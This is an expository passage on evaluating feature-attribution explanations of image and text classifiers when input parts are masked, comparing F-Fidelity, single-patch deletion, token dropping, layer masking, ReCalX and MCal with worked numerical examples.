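However, a mask that is possible in training may never occur. A digit image has 784 pixels, so masking each with a probability of 0.5 leaves about 392 visible, give or take 14. EVAL-X's training would practically never include an image with one visible pixel. Its low accuracy on such images is believable because one pixel can't identify a digit, but in general the training masks need to resemble the test masks in size and shape. For example, training with only scattered missing pixels doesn't include any holes the size of a dog's face.

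### Outputs that training never determined

Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) argue in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* that the usual case for retraining is incomplete. If a tester replaces some features and a trained model's confidence falls, the replacement certainly caused the fall. Asking what the model would have done if it had been trained on such inputs means asking about a different model.

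Hase and colleagues argue that people expect an explanation to reflect what the model learned from data. On unfamiliar inputs, however, the model's output depends heavily on chance factors such as the random starting weights and the order of the training examples. They call the resulting explanations "socially misaligned" because people misunderstand what kind of information the explanations convey.

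One example is BERT, a language model, trained to label single words as positive or negative. To remove a word, a tester replaces it with a mask marker that never appeared in this training. The word's importance is the model's output for the word minus its output for the marker. Suppose two copies of the model, trained from different random starting points, both give "excellent" a 0.95 probability of being positive. If one copy gives the marker 0.50 and the other gives it 0.90, the word's importance is 0.45 in the first copy and 0.05 in the second, although both learned the same thing about the word.

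If a model never receives a mask marker in normal use, its output for the marker plays no part in its ordinary predictions. A faithful explanation therefore need not include the starting weights' effect on that output, even though those weights are part of the model.

Hase and colleagues' remedy, counterfactual training, adds to each training batch a masked copy of every text in it, with the same label. Each copy keeps a random 5, 10, 20 or 50% of the tokens (words or pieces of words). They use random masks because generating explanations during training would take too much compute.

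All their experiments were on text. Across six data sets, counterfactual training reduced accuracy on intact texts by 0.7 points on average. When they removed random tokens, models trained this way were up to 22.9 points more accurate than ordinary ones, and the method of removal hardly mattered any more.

Explanations often scored worse on the prepared models. One method that Hase and colleagues tested tries random sets of tokens and keeps the best. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages, removing the tokens it chose lowered confidence by 55.8 points in ordinary models but by only 31.6 in prepared ones. Hase and colleagues conclude that searches can more easily push confidence towards 0 or 1 when inputs are out-of-distribution, which fits the tiny pixel subsets that Carter and colleagues found. But preparation may also have taught the models to predict from fewer words,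 which would also reduce the drop.

Image classifiers seem to need this preparation more than text classifiers do. In *F-Fidelity*, Zheng, Shirani and colleagues (2024) removed a random 10% of the input to several kinds of model. The accuracy of a small recurrent network that classifies the sentiment of sentences fell only from 82.5% to 79.8%. The accuracy of a ResNet on CIFAR-100, a set of 32-by-32-pixel photographs in 100 classes, fell from 73.2% to 41.8%. After fine-tuning (further training) on randomly masked images, the ResNet scored 73.0% with the same share of pixels removed. The remaining pixels therefore contained enough information, and most of the 31-point loss looks like an artefact.

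### F-Fidelity step by step

F-Fidelity combines this kind of fine-tuning with a limit on how much the tester removes:

1. Copy the classifier and fine-tune the copy on images with up to a share β of their pixels set to zero at random. The default is β = 0.1.
2. Compute an attribution map for a test image and select its s highest-scored pixels.
3. Set a random half of these pixels to zero, but never more than a share β of the whole image.
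4. Check whether the copy still labels the image correctly, and average the result over 50 random draws.
5. Do the same with the pixels that the map did not select.

The score for the selected pixels is the copy's accuracy on intact images minus its accuracy after the removal. A good map should produce a large drop in accuracy here and a small one in step 5. The tester repeats the procedure, selecting between 5% and 95% of the pixels.

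The cap in step 3 is:

pixels removed = the smaller of 0.5 × s and β × (all pixels in the image)

A CIFAR-100 image has 32 × 32 = 1,024 pixels, so with β = 0.1 the tester can remove at most 102.

| Share of pixels selected | Pixels selected | Half of them | Pixels removed | Share of selected pixels removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 51 | 25 | 25 | 49% |
| 20% | 205 | 102 | 102 | 50% |
| 50% | 512 | 256 | 102 | 20% |
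| 95% | 973 | 486 | 102 | 10% |

The cap takes effect once the selection exceeds 20% of the image. As the selection grows further, the tester removes the same number of pixels from a larger area. With 95% selected, this is almost the same as removing pixels at random from the whole image, so a good map can hardly do better than a bad one.

This dilution can also help estimate how many pixels matter. If the important pixels form a distinct group and the map ranks them first, the loss grows until the selection covers the whole group. Once the cap also applies, adding unimportant pixels makes the loss shrink. Zheng and colleagues prove this under idealised assumptions. On coloured handwritten digits that filled between 10% and 25% of the picture, the curves followed the predicted pattern, although the changes were gradual. The estimate depends on the accuracy of the map's ranking, which is what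 the tester usually wants to check.

### Six maps in a known order

To test F-Fidelity, Zheng and colleagues took attribution maps from established methods and made six versions of each, mixing in from 0% to 100% random noise. The versions with less noise should score better.

The table shows how well each evaluation method recovered this order when it removed the highest-scored pixels. The figures are rank correlations, with signs set so that 1 means the correct order and −1 the reverse. The "random subsets" column gives results for a test that also removes only a random part of the selected pixels, but uses the original network and no cap.

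| Data set and network | Map before adding noise | Plain deletion | ROAR | Random subsets | F-Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, ResNet | SmoothGrad-Squared | 0.68 | 0.66 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet | Grad-CAM | −0.81 | −0.99 | −0.20 | 0.60 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet | LayerCAM | −0.77 | −0.98 | −0.26 | 0.26 |
| Tiny-ImageNet, ResNet | SmoothGrad-Squared | 0.69 | 0.83 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
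| Tiny-ImageNet, ResNet | Grad-CAM | 0.97 | −0.63 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| CIFAR-100, vision transformer | SmoothGrad-Squared | 0.94 | 0.94 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Tiny-ImageNet, vision transformer | SmoothGrad-Squared | 0.82 | 0.83 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

F-Fidelity did at least as well as the others in every row. When the tests removed the lowest-scored pixels instead, all four recovered the correct order.

Plain deletion and ROAR almost reversed the order for Grad-CAM on CIFAR-100, giving noisier maps better scores than the original. We would expect this from plain deletion if scattered pixels do extra damage, because noise breaks up Grad-CAM's solid regions. ROAR's failure is more surprising, since solid masks usually remove more information from a retrained network. Zheng and colleagues suggest mask leakage or poorly converged training as the cause.

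Removing random subsets accounted for most of the improvement over plain deletion and was enough for a perfect score in five of the seven rows. This may be because pixels drawn at random from a solid region are scattered, so the maps differ less in how many unnatural edges they create. Fine-tuning and the cap improved the overall ranking only for Grad-CAM and LayerCAM on CIFAR-100, and for LayerCAM the agreement remained weak.

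The test has a weakness, because noise makes a map both less accurate and more scattered. A simple measure of smoothness would probably put the six Grad-CAM maps in the correct order without running the classifier. A poor result is therefore strong evidence against an evaluation method, but a perfect result is weaker evidence in its favour.

F-Fidelity is also faster than ROAR because it fine-tunes the model only once. Comparing two attribution methods on Tiny-ImageNet took 4,026 seconds with F-Fidelity and 7,378 with ROAR, and the gap grows with each added method.

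### Deleting one patch from a prepared network

Hesse and colleagues' in-domain single deletion score matches training and testing more closely. They divide each ImageNet photograph into 16 square patches and fine-tune a network for 30 passes through the data. In half the training images, chosen at random, they delete one random patch by setting it to zero, which corresponds to the average colour.

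To grade a map, they delete each of the 16 patches in turn and record how far the logit of the correct class falls. They then add up the map's scores within each patch. The result for an image is the rank correlation between the two lists, and the final score is the average over all test images. In a made-up example with only four patches, the logit drops are 3.0, 1.0, 0.5 and 0.1, and the map's totals for the same patches are 0.6, 0.1, 0.2 and 0. The map swaps only the second and third patches, so the correlation is 0.8.

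Training and testing use the same proportions of intact images and images with one missing patch. The score depends only on ranks, so rescaling a network's outputs doesn't change it. This means the score can also be used to compare different networks.

The table gives some results for ResNet-50 before and after this fine-tuning.

| Attribution method | Original network | Prepared network |
|---|---|---|
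| Integrated gradients, random-noise baseline | 0.261 | 0.255 |
| The same, ignoring signs | 0.209 | 0.125 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.342 | 0.236 |
| Integrated gradients, zero baseline | 0.208 | 0.196 |
| RISE | 0.192 | 0.131 |
| Plain gradient, ignoring signs | 0.183 | 0.127 |
| Integrated gradients with SmoothGrad | 0.090 | 0.049 |

Grad-CAM ranked first on the original network, but after preparation it ranked below integrated gradients with a noise baseline. Across all the methods, the rankings before and after preparation had a correlation of 0.89, so preparation changed some positions but left the overall order largely the same. The best general-purpose method scored only about 0.25.

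Adding SmoothGrad lowered the score of every method Hesse and colleagues tried it with. Ignoring the signs of the attributions also hurt the better methods, although it had helped in ordinary deletion tests. They suspect that an attribution's size matters more when a test removes much of the image, and its sign matters more when the test removes little. In support of this, they found that signed maps also did better in a long deletion test when the map was recomputed after each step.

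BagNet-33, a network designed to be easier to explain, had the highest score, 0.797. It evaluates small pieces of the image separately and averages the evidence. Deleting one patch therefore has an effect close to that patch's own contribution, so this test suits BagNet-33 unusually well. B-cos, another network designed for explanation, scored 0.314.

Network design consistently affected scores. Most attribution methods scored higher on VGG-16 than on ResNet-50, and lower on a vision transformer. Scores fell as ResNets became deeper or wider, and rose after Hesse and colleagues removed batch normalisation and bias terms. Maps computed for logits scored higher than those for softmax probabilities. More accurate networks generally had lower scores, so there may be a trade-off between accuracy and ease of explanation. The architectures tested were already several years old in 2024.

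The choice of filler hardly mattered, unlike in ordinary deletion tests. When Hesse and colleagues trained and tested with random noise or blur instead of zeros, the rankings of methods correlated with the original ranking at 0.99 and 0.96. Training a network with a filler seems to remove most of that filler's own effect.

### Evidence that one deletion can't reveal

Like occlusion, the single deletion score misses redundant evidence. If a photograph contains two dogs and the network needs only one, a map that correctly highlights both scores worse than one that highlights neither.

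Madsen, Reddy and Chandar note the same limitation for text in *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* (2024), where one word may become important only after another is masked. Hesse and colleagues accept this simplification, as they did for *FunnyBirds*, arguing that every explanation has to simplify and that no particular degree of simplification is correct. That is reasonable for comparing maps that assign one score per patch, but someone who wants to know whether a classifier uses the second dog needs to delete both dogs.

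The score also can't measure how a map distributes importance within a patch, which is 56 pixels wide in a standard 224-pixel image. Rankings were similar with 64 smaller patches, but most methods scored between 0 and 0.06, too close together to separate them well. F-Fidelity removes many pixels at once, so it can detect some redundant evidence, but its cap on removal may leave much of that evidence in place.

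### When the changed model matters

Fine-tuning reduces the artefact by changing the network, so the test results apply to the fine-tuned network rather than the original. The change can be small. Hesse and colleagues report that fine-tuning ResNet-50 raised its accuracy on intact photographs from 76.1% to 76.9%. The probability of the correct class changed by 0.049 on average, compared with a difference of 0.133 between ResNet-50 and VGG-16. A second ResNet-50 with different starting weights would have been a stricter comparison than VGG-16.

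Zheng and colleagues found that fine-tuning with a larger β made the copy more robust but reduced its agreement with the original's predictions. Their vision transformer also lost about three points of accuracy on intact CIFAR-100 images.

Two networks that agree on every intact image may still use different evidence. In the example where every X-ray with a tumour also has a small cross, the original network might rely only on the cross. Random masks hide the cross in some training images, so a fine-tuned copy may learn to recognise the tumour as well. Both networks would still label every intact X-ray identically.

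This is a serious problem for someone auditing a deployed network, because deleting the cross might hardly affect the copy, and the auditor would wrongly conclude that the hospital's network doesn't depend on it. F-Fidelity is particularly vulnerable because it uses the copy to grade maps of the original network, so a map that correctly highlights the cross could get a poor score. Hesse and colleagues compute their maps for the prepared network, which avoids this mismatch but doesn't test the original network.

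Madsen and colleagues propose preparing the model before deploying it, so that the tested model is the one in use. They fine-tune language models on texts with a random share of the tokens masked, from 0 to 100%, while leaving half of each batch intact. Before grading an explanation, they run a statistical test on the model's internal activations to check whether the masked texts look out-of-distribution. They point out that such a test can reveal a problem but never prove there is none.

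Training with random masks is the cleanest answer to the out-of-distribution objection, but an auditor who receives a finished network cannot use it. Cai and colleagues refit only the last layer, which preserves more of the original network. Sridhar and colleagues correct the outputs without changing the network.

Choosing between explanation methods requires only that they rank in roughly the same order on the original network and on the prepared copy. Hesse and colleagues found fairly stable rankings across VGG-16, ResNet-50 and a vision transformer, which differ from one another far more than a network should differ from its fine-tuned copy.

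Methods that themselves remove parts of the input may be an exception, because preparation can make their altered inputs familiar to the model. Madsen and colleagues found these methods more faithful than gradient methods on their prepared language models. This advantage may not hold for an unprepared image classifier, where occlusion and LIME also measure the effects of the filler.

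## Leaving patches out and correcting the output

Retraining or fine-tuning a network on images with filler brings the filler into the training distribution, but it also changes the network. A tester can instead keep the weights fixed and either leave the missing pixels out of the network's calculations or use filler and correct the outputs afterwards.

### Deleting tokens from a vision transformer

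In a standard vision transformer, each of the 196 patches (16 pixels square) becomes a token, a list of numbers that encodes the patch's content and position. The tokens then pass through a series of self-attention layers, in which each token collects information from the others as a weighted average:

update to token i = sum over tokens j of aᵢⱼ × vⱼ, where aᵢⱼ = exp(sᵢⱼ) / sum of exp(sᵢₖ) over all tokens k

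Here vⱼ is the information that token j supplies, and sᵢⱼ is a score for how relevant token j is to token i. The formula works for any number of tokens, so Jain and colleagues delete the unwanted tokens before the first attention layer and run the network on the rest. The remaining tokens keep their original position codes, so the network still treats a patch from the top right corner as being in that corner.

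Suppose a token gives attention weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 to three patches. If the tester deletes the first patch, the other two weights become 0.6 and 0.4, and nothing from the deleted patch enters the weighted average. If the tester paints the patch black instead, its token still receives a share of the weight and passes information about the black pixels to the other tokens. Attention masking leaves the unwanted tokens in the sequence but sets their weights to zero, which has the same effect as deleting them.

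Token dropping is coarse because Jain and colleagues drop the whole token if a mask covers any part of its patch. Removing one pixel in 256 at random would therefore delete about 63% of the patches, so the method can't test maps at the level of single pixels. A token is either present or absent, so the method also doesn't work with Fong and Vedaldi's mask search, which depends on fading each region gradually.

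### What token dropping changed

Jain and colleagues (2022) dropped half of the tokens from a vision transformer's input. Its predictions stayed spread almost evenly over the 1,000 classes, whereas ResNet-50's had been concentrated in a few. The transformer kept its original label for most images even when large parts were missing, and when the label changed, the new one tended to be related in meaning to the original.

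This comparison changes both the architecture and the method of removal. To separate their effects, Jain and colleagues also tested the transformer with patches blacked out instead of dropped. It still did much better than ResNet-50 on all three measures, so part of the improvement comes from the transformer itself. Dropping the tokens improved the results further.

LIME's explanations of the transformer were the same for all eight fill colours only because token dropping uses no fill. The deletion test that had failed to distinguish four explanations of ResNet-50 was more informative on the transformer. Deletions guided by LIME's explanation of that transformer changed the most predictions, followed by those guided by its explanation of a second transformer with a different random starting point. Those guided by the explanation of ResNet-50 or by the random ranking changed few.

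We would expect this order if LIME had found patches that the transformer relies on. However, LIME and the test both removed patches by dropping tokens, so any quirk in how the network responds to missing tokens would affect both LIME's explanation and the test, in LIME's favour.

Jain and colleagues trained new networks on images with half of the patches missing. This greatly changed how ResNet-50 responded to missing patches but made little difference to the transformer. They concluded that a tester can examine the original transformer without retraining it, which avoids the objection that the test applies to a different network.

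### A short sequence is unfamiliar too

A transformer trained on whole images has always received 196 patches. If it receives only 50, it averages over fewer tokens and the sequence of positions has gaps. Training doesn't constrain its output here either. The retraining experiment suggests that the effect on ImageNet labels is small, but a deletion curve usually records confidence, which can shift without changing the label.

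Later results on medical images are less encouraging. Sridhar and colleagues applied attention masking to a vision transformer that classifies chest X-rays. The skew in its predicted classes, averaged over masking rates, was 0.150 nats, compared with 0.170 with black patches. On brain scans, an earlier version of their study reports 0.140 with attention masking and 0.118 with black patches, so leaving the patches out slightly increased the skew.

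Some skew is legitimate when little of a scan remains, but this can't explain much of the result on brain scans, since a network fine-tuned on masked scans had a skew of only 0.0007. Another possible reason for the result is that medical scans are much more alike than ImageNet photographs. Sridhar and colleagues note that nobody knows how the variety of the data affects missingness bias.

They found a similar problem outside vision with XGBoost, a program that combines many decision trees and accepts tables with missing entries. On a table of breast cancer measurements, leaving entries missing gave a skew of 0.213, compared with 0.102 when they filled the gaps with average values. XGBoost sends a missing value down a default branch of each tree. If the training table has no gaps, training provides no evidence about which branch is best, so the model can accept incomplete input without having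 been trained to handle it.

### Layer masking for convolutional networks

Convolutional networks can't drop patches, so Balasubramanian and Feizi proposed layer masking as the nearest equivalent. Each layer receives a grid of values and a mask of ones (kept) and zeros (removed), and passes both to the next layer.

The difficulty lies at the edge of the hole, where a filter covers both kept and removed cells. If the network discarded every result from such positions, the visible region would shrink at each layer and could soon vanish. If it kept them and filled the hole with zeros, the sudden change would trigger filters that detect edges. Layer masking keeps these results but first extends the visible values into the hole, in three steps for a filter of width k:

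1. Fill each removed cell that touches a known cell with the average of its known neighbours, including diagonal ones. Repeat this k times, moving further into the hole.
2. Apply the filter to the padded grid.
3. Mark an output cell as kept if the filter covered at least one kept cell.

The third step is the same as max-pooling the mask, which means taking the highest mask value under the filter.

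The example grid has three rows and five columns, with the last three columns missing, and the filter is three cells wide. The table shows the padded grid and the mask for each row.

| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 | Column 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top row | 2 | 4 | 5 | 5.5 | 5.75 |
| Middle row | 2 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Bottom row | 2 | 8 | 7 | 6.5 | 6.25 |
| Mask before the layer | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
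| Mask after the layer | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The top cell in column 3 has two known neighbours, 4 and 6, so its value is 5. If the filter instead subtracts the value on the left from the value on the right, it gives 6 − 6 = 0 at column 3 of the middle row. With zeros in the hole, it would have given 0 − 6 = −6, a strong response to an edge that isn't in the photograph. The filter also produces values in columns 4 and 5, but the next layer treats them as missing.

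The mask has gained a column, so the hole shrinks as the image passes through the network. ResNets slow this shrinking with shortcuts that carry values past some layers. Where a shortcut rejoins the main path, layer masking multiplies the two masks, so a cell stays missing if either mask marks it as missing. Near the end, the network normally averages its values over the whole grid, but layer masking averages only the kept cells.

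### When layer masking helps

Balasubramanian and Feizi tested two versions of ResNet-50, a standard one and one whose training included images with grey patches. They removed 16 by 16 squares in three orders and averaged the accuracy over the whole run.

| Network and removal method | Random order | Most salient first | Least salient first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, grey | 0.240 | 0.374 | 0.621 |
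| Standard, layer masking | 0.577 | 0.484 | 0.703 |
| Trained with grey patches, grey | 0.723 | 0.624 | 0.807 |
| Trained with grey patches, layer masking | 0.605 | 0.540 | 0.749 |

On the standard network, layer masking made random removal less damaging than removing the most salient squares first, as it should be, and kept accuracy above 70% with half of the squares gone. But filling the squares with grey worked better for the network trained with grey patches, and for EfficientNet and MobileNet, two smaller designs with similar training. A tester therefore needs to know how a network was trained before choosing a removal method.

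Layer masking probably does not create a real gap. Averaged over three segment shapes and all three orders, accuracy on the standard network was 0.440 with grey and 0.560 with layer masking. When Balasubramanian and Feizi replaced the neighbour averages with zeros but kept the rest of the method, accuracy fell to 0.450. Most of the benefit therefore depends on a smooth fill at the edge of the hole, and tracking which cells are missing adds little accuracy without it.

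The pixels under the mask don't affect the output, but the shape of the mask still can. For example, a hole shaped like sunglasses suggests sunglasses. To test for this, Balasubramanian and Feizi covered the object in each photograph, then cut the mask into quarters and moved each quarter to the opposite corner. The rearranged mask covers an equal area but no longer traces the object.

Layer masking gave lower average accuracy than black or grey fill when the object was covered, and higher average accuracy with the rearranged mask. The researchers took this larger gap as a sign that the network relied less on the mask's shape. The gap is an imperfect measure, because a filler that ruined every prediction would produce no gap. The low accuracy with the object covered is better evidence, since all three methods hid the same pixels.

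Layer masking also improved LIME's explanations of the standard network. Balasubramanian and Feizi removed the 20 highest-scored squares and filled them with grey. Accuracy fell to 0.334 when LIME had used layer masking, to 0.609 when it had used grey, and to 0.701 when it had used black. The result is fairly convincing because the test used grey, which should have favoured the explanations made with grey.

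### Multiplying confidence by familiarity

Token dropping and layer masking both require access to the inside of the network. An earlier proposal changes only the way the tester uses the outputs. Qiu, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Resisting Out-of-Distribution Data Problem in Perturbation of XAI*, were concerned that classifiers are overconfident on strange images. They multiply the class probability for each masked image by an inlier score, which is meant to measure how closely the image resembles the training data:

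inlier score = (h(masked) − h(grey)) / (h(original) − h(grey))

A separately trained network computes h, the similarity between an image and the class it most resembles. The score is 0 for an entirely grey image and 1 for the original, and is clipped to this range. RISE weights each mask by the adjusted probability, occlusion subtracts the adjusted probability from the original confidence, and LIME fits its linear model to the adjusted probabilities.

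The correction can only lower confidence, so it helps if the filler has raised confidence too far. Otherwise it can make the error worse. If hiding a dog's face lowers the classifier's confidence to 0.40 when an ideal reader's would be 0.70, an inlier score of 0.6 reduces it further to 0.24, and the artefact grows from 0.30 to 0.46. The inlier score also measures similarity to a class, so an ordinary photograph of a lawn could get a low score simply because the dog is no longer in it.

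Qiu and colleagues tested the correction on RISE's maps of ResNet-50. The area under the ordinary deletion curve improved slightly on ImageNet, from 0.116 to 0.113, but worsened on Pascal VOC, a smaller collection of photographs, from 0.187 to 0.212. They also multiplied the deletion curve by the inlier score. On this measure the VOC maps improved from 0.120 to 0.083, but this is weak evidence for the correction because the same score adjusted both the maps and the test.

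The correction was more useful for about 7% of images, for which RISE produced nearly the same map whatever the picture showed. This typically happened when the object filled the frame and the class probability hardly varied between masks. For these images, the ordinary deletion area on ImageNet fell from 0.411 to 0.354. In a study of 39 people, participants preferred the corrected RISE maps, although this shows only that the maps looked more convincing. Training the extra network for ImageNet took 144 hours on four graphics processors.

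### A different temperature for each masking level

A correction should be able to raise confidence as well as lower it. Decker and colleagues do this by dividing the logits by a constant called a temperature before applying softmax. A temperature above 1 makes the probabilities more even, and one below 1 makes them more extreme. A single temperature fitted on intact images had made their vision transformer's calibration on masked images worse. Their method, ReCalX, instead fits one for each level of masking:

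1. Divide the possible masking levels into ten ranges, from 0–10% to 90–100%.
2. For each range, make ten randomly masked copies of each of 200 labelled images.
3. Choose the temperature that gives the lowest average logarithmic loss on these 2,000 copies.
4. When explaining a prediction, use the temperature for the share of pixels masked.

With masked pixels filled with zeros, ReCalX reduced the worst calibration errors on ImageNet by 85% to 97%, to 0.013 nats for ResNet-50, 0.008 for the vision transformer and 0.030 for SigLIP.

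A temperature can't change which class ranks first. If the logits are 5 for dog, 3 for cat and 1 for ball, a temperature of 2 lowers the probability of dog from 0.87 to 0.67 and raises that of ball from 0.02 to 0.09. If the photograph shows a ball, the network still predicts "dog", but with less confidence. ReCalX would likewise keep a "crossword puzzle" label and change only its confidence.

Decker and colleagues also derive a limit on how far miscalibration can distort an individual explanation. With probability at least 1 − δ:

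average squared error of the scores ≤ 2 × worst calibration error + √(8 × ln(1/δ))

The limit is too loose to be useful. For 95% certainty, δ is 0.05 and the second term is 4.9 even if the calibration is perfect. Shapley values computed from probabilities lie between −1 and 1, so the squared error can't exceed 4 anyway.

The experiments provide better support for the correction. Small changes to an image altered its explanation less after the correction, for all the networks and explanation methods tested. For LIME on the vision transformer, the average change fell from 1.50 to 1.16. On tabular electricity data, retraining the network without the three highest-ranked features raised its loss by 33% with the corrected ranking, compared with 24% with the original. The retraining tests used only tabular data, so they don't show whether explanations of image classifiers became more faithful.

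*Why Uncertainty Calibration Matters for Reliable Perturbation-based Explanations* (Decker, Tresp and Buettner, 2025) reports that the corrected maps also agreed better with the areas people consider important, but this agreement doesn't test what the network uses.

### MCal

A correction that can change the predicted class has to treat the logits differently from one another. Sridhar and colleagues do this in a method called MCal, which applies an affine map to the logits z of the unchanged network:

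corrected logits = Wz + b

W is a square table of weights and b is a list of constants, one for each class, so each corrected logit is a weighted sum of all the original logits plus a constant. The brain scans have four classes, so the map has 4 × 4 + 4 = 20 adjustable numbers. To fit them, Sridhar and colleagues mask images at random and train the map to give each masked image the class that the network predicted for the intact one, which doesn't require the true labels.

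Suppose black patches shift a network's predictions towards "healthy". A masked scan with a tumour has logits of 2.0 for healthy and 1.2 for tumour, while a masked healthy scan has 3.0 and 0.2, so the network calls both healthy. Subtracting 1.5 from every healthy logit changes the first pair to 0.5 and 1.2, and the prediction becomes "tumour" with a probability of 0.67. The second pair becomes 1.5 and 0.2, so the prediction stays "healthy". Correcting the logits can separate the two scans only because their logits still differ after masking.

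The fit is a convex problem, which means that any local minimum is also a global one. For one image with target class c, the loss is:

loss = −(corrected logit of c) + ln(sum of exp(corrected logit k) over all classes k)

The first term is linear in the corrected logits and the second is convex. The corrected logits are linear in the entries of W and b, so the loss is convex in those entries, and so is its average over all images. Training therefore can't get stuck in a poor local solution, but this guarantee covers only the loss on the images used for fitting. Sridhar and colleagues warn of overfitting when there are many classes, and for the 1,000 classes of ImageNet the map would have 1,001,000 adjustable numbers.

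They recommend fitting a separate map for each masking rate, since the bias depends on how much is missing. For images, they used 16 rates, from 0 to 15/16. Each fit took at most five seconds. The table compares the skew in predicted classes, averaged over these rates. The brain-scan figures come from the earlier version of the study.

| Method | Brain scans | Chest X-rays |
|---|---|---|
| Black patches, no correction | 0.118 | 0.170 |
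| Average colour instead of black | 0.151 | 0.097 |
| Fine-tuning on masked images | 0.0007 | 0.027 |
| MCal | 0.0074 | 0.0088 |

MCal removed most of the skew in both cases. It did better than fine-tuning on the chest X-rays but far worse on the brain scans. The comparison gave MCal an advantage, because it had a separate map for each masking rate, while a single fine-tuned network was used for all of them. Sridhar and colleagues report that MCal with only one map usually does worse than fine-tuning.

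Skew is also an easy target for MCal. At the minimum of the loss, the derivative with respect to each constant in b is zero, which implies:

average corrected probability of class k = share of intact images that the network assigned to class k

This holds for the images used in the fit, whether or not any evidence remains in them after masking. The skew is calculated from top labels rather than probabilities, so it may not reach zero, but the fit pushes it towards zero. The improved accuracy on masked images is stronger evidence that MCal recovers information.

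From these results, Sridhar and colleagues conclude that missingness bias is often a superficial problem in the outputs rather than a deep flaw in the network. That seems reasonable for medical classifiers with a few classes, but it may not hold for other classifiers. Cai and colleagues refitted a network's whole last layer on CIFAR-10, which can produce every correction that MCal can, as well as others. This recovered far less accuracy than full retraining, so most of the usable information had apparently been lost before the last layer.

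### Restoring a prediction after its evidence has gone

MCal is trained to reproduce the prediction for the intact image, even when the mask hides everything that supported that prediction. This could teach it to restore predictions that ought to change, but random masks limit the risk. For example, all fully black scans produce the same logits, so MCal's output must be the same for all of them. Its best output is the overall class frequencies, which an ideal reader would also give if the network's predictions on intact scans were correct.

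The danger is greater when a deletion test uses masks that aren't random. Suppose several randomly masked scans have the same logits, and the network predicted "tumour" for 80% of them before masking. In most of these scans the tumour is still visible, and the black patches have only lowered the tumour logit. MCal correctly learns to assign these logits a tumour probability of 0.80.

A deletion test then removes the same share of a scan, but starts with the tumour. If the logits are the same, MCal again returns 0.80, although an ideal reader with no other evidence might give a base rate of 0.40. If the confidence on the intact scan was 0.95, the tester records a drop of 0.15 when it should be 0.55, and concludes that the tumour hardly mattered. ReCalX has the same weakness because it also fits its temperatures on random masks, but the effect is milder because it can't change the predicted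 class.

In Sridhar and colleagues' measurements, removing the features that LIME or SHAP ranked highest lowered the network's confidence less after correction with MCal than before. They count this as an improvement in robustness, but acknowledge that a larger drop would indicate that the features were critical to the prediction. The smaller drop could mean either that MCal removed an artefact or that it restored a prediction without evidence.

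Masking tumours that a radiologist has outlined would help distinguish the two. With the tumour hidden, the corrected probability should fall to about the base rate, unless the surrounding tissue contains other signs of disease. Fitting the maps on masks like those in the deletion test would be a more direct remedy, but the masks' shapes could then reveal the class, as they do in ROAR.
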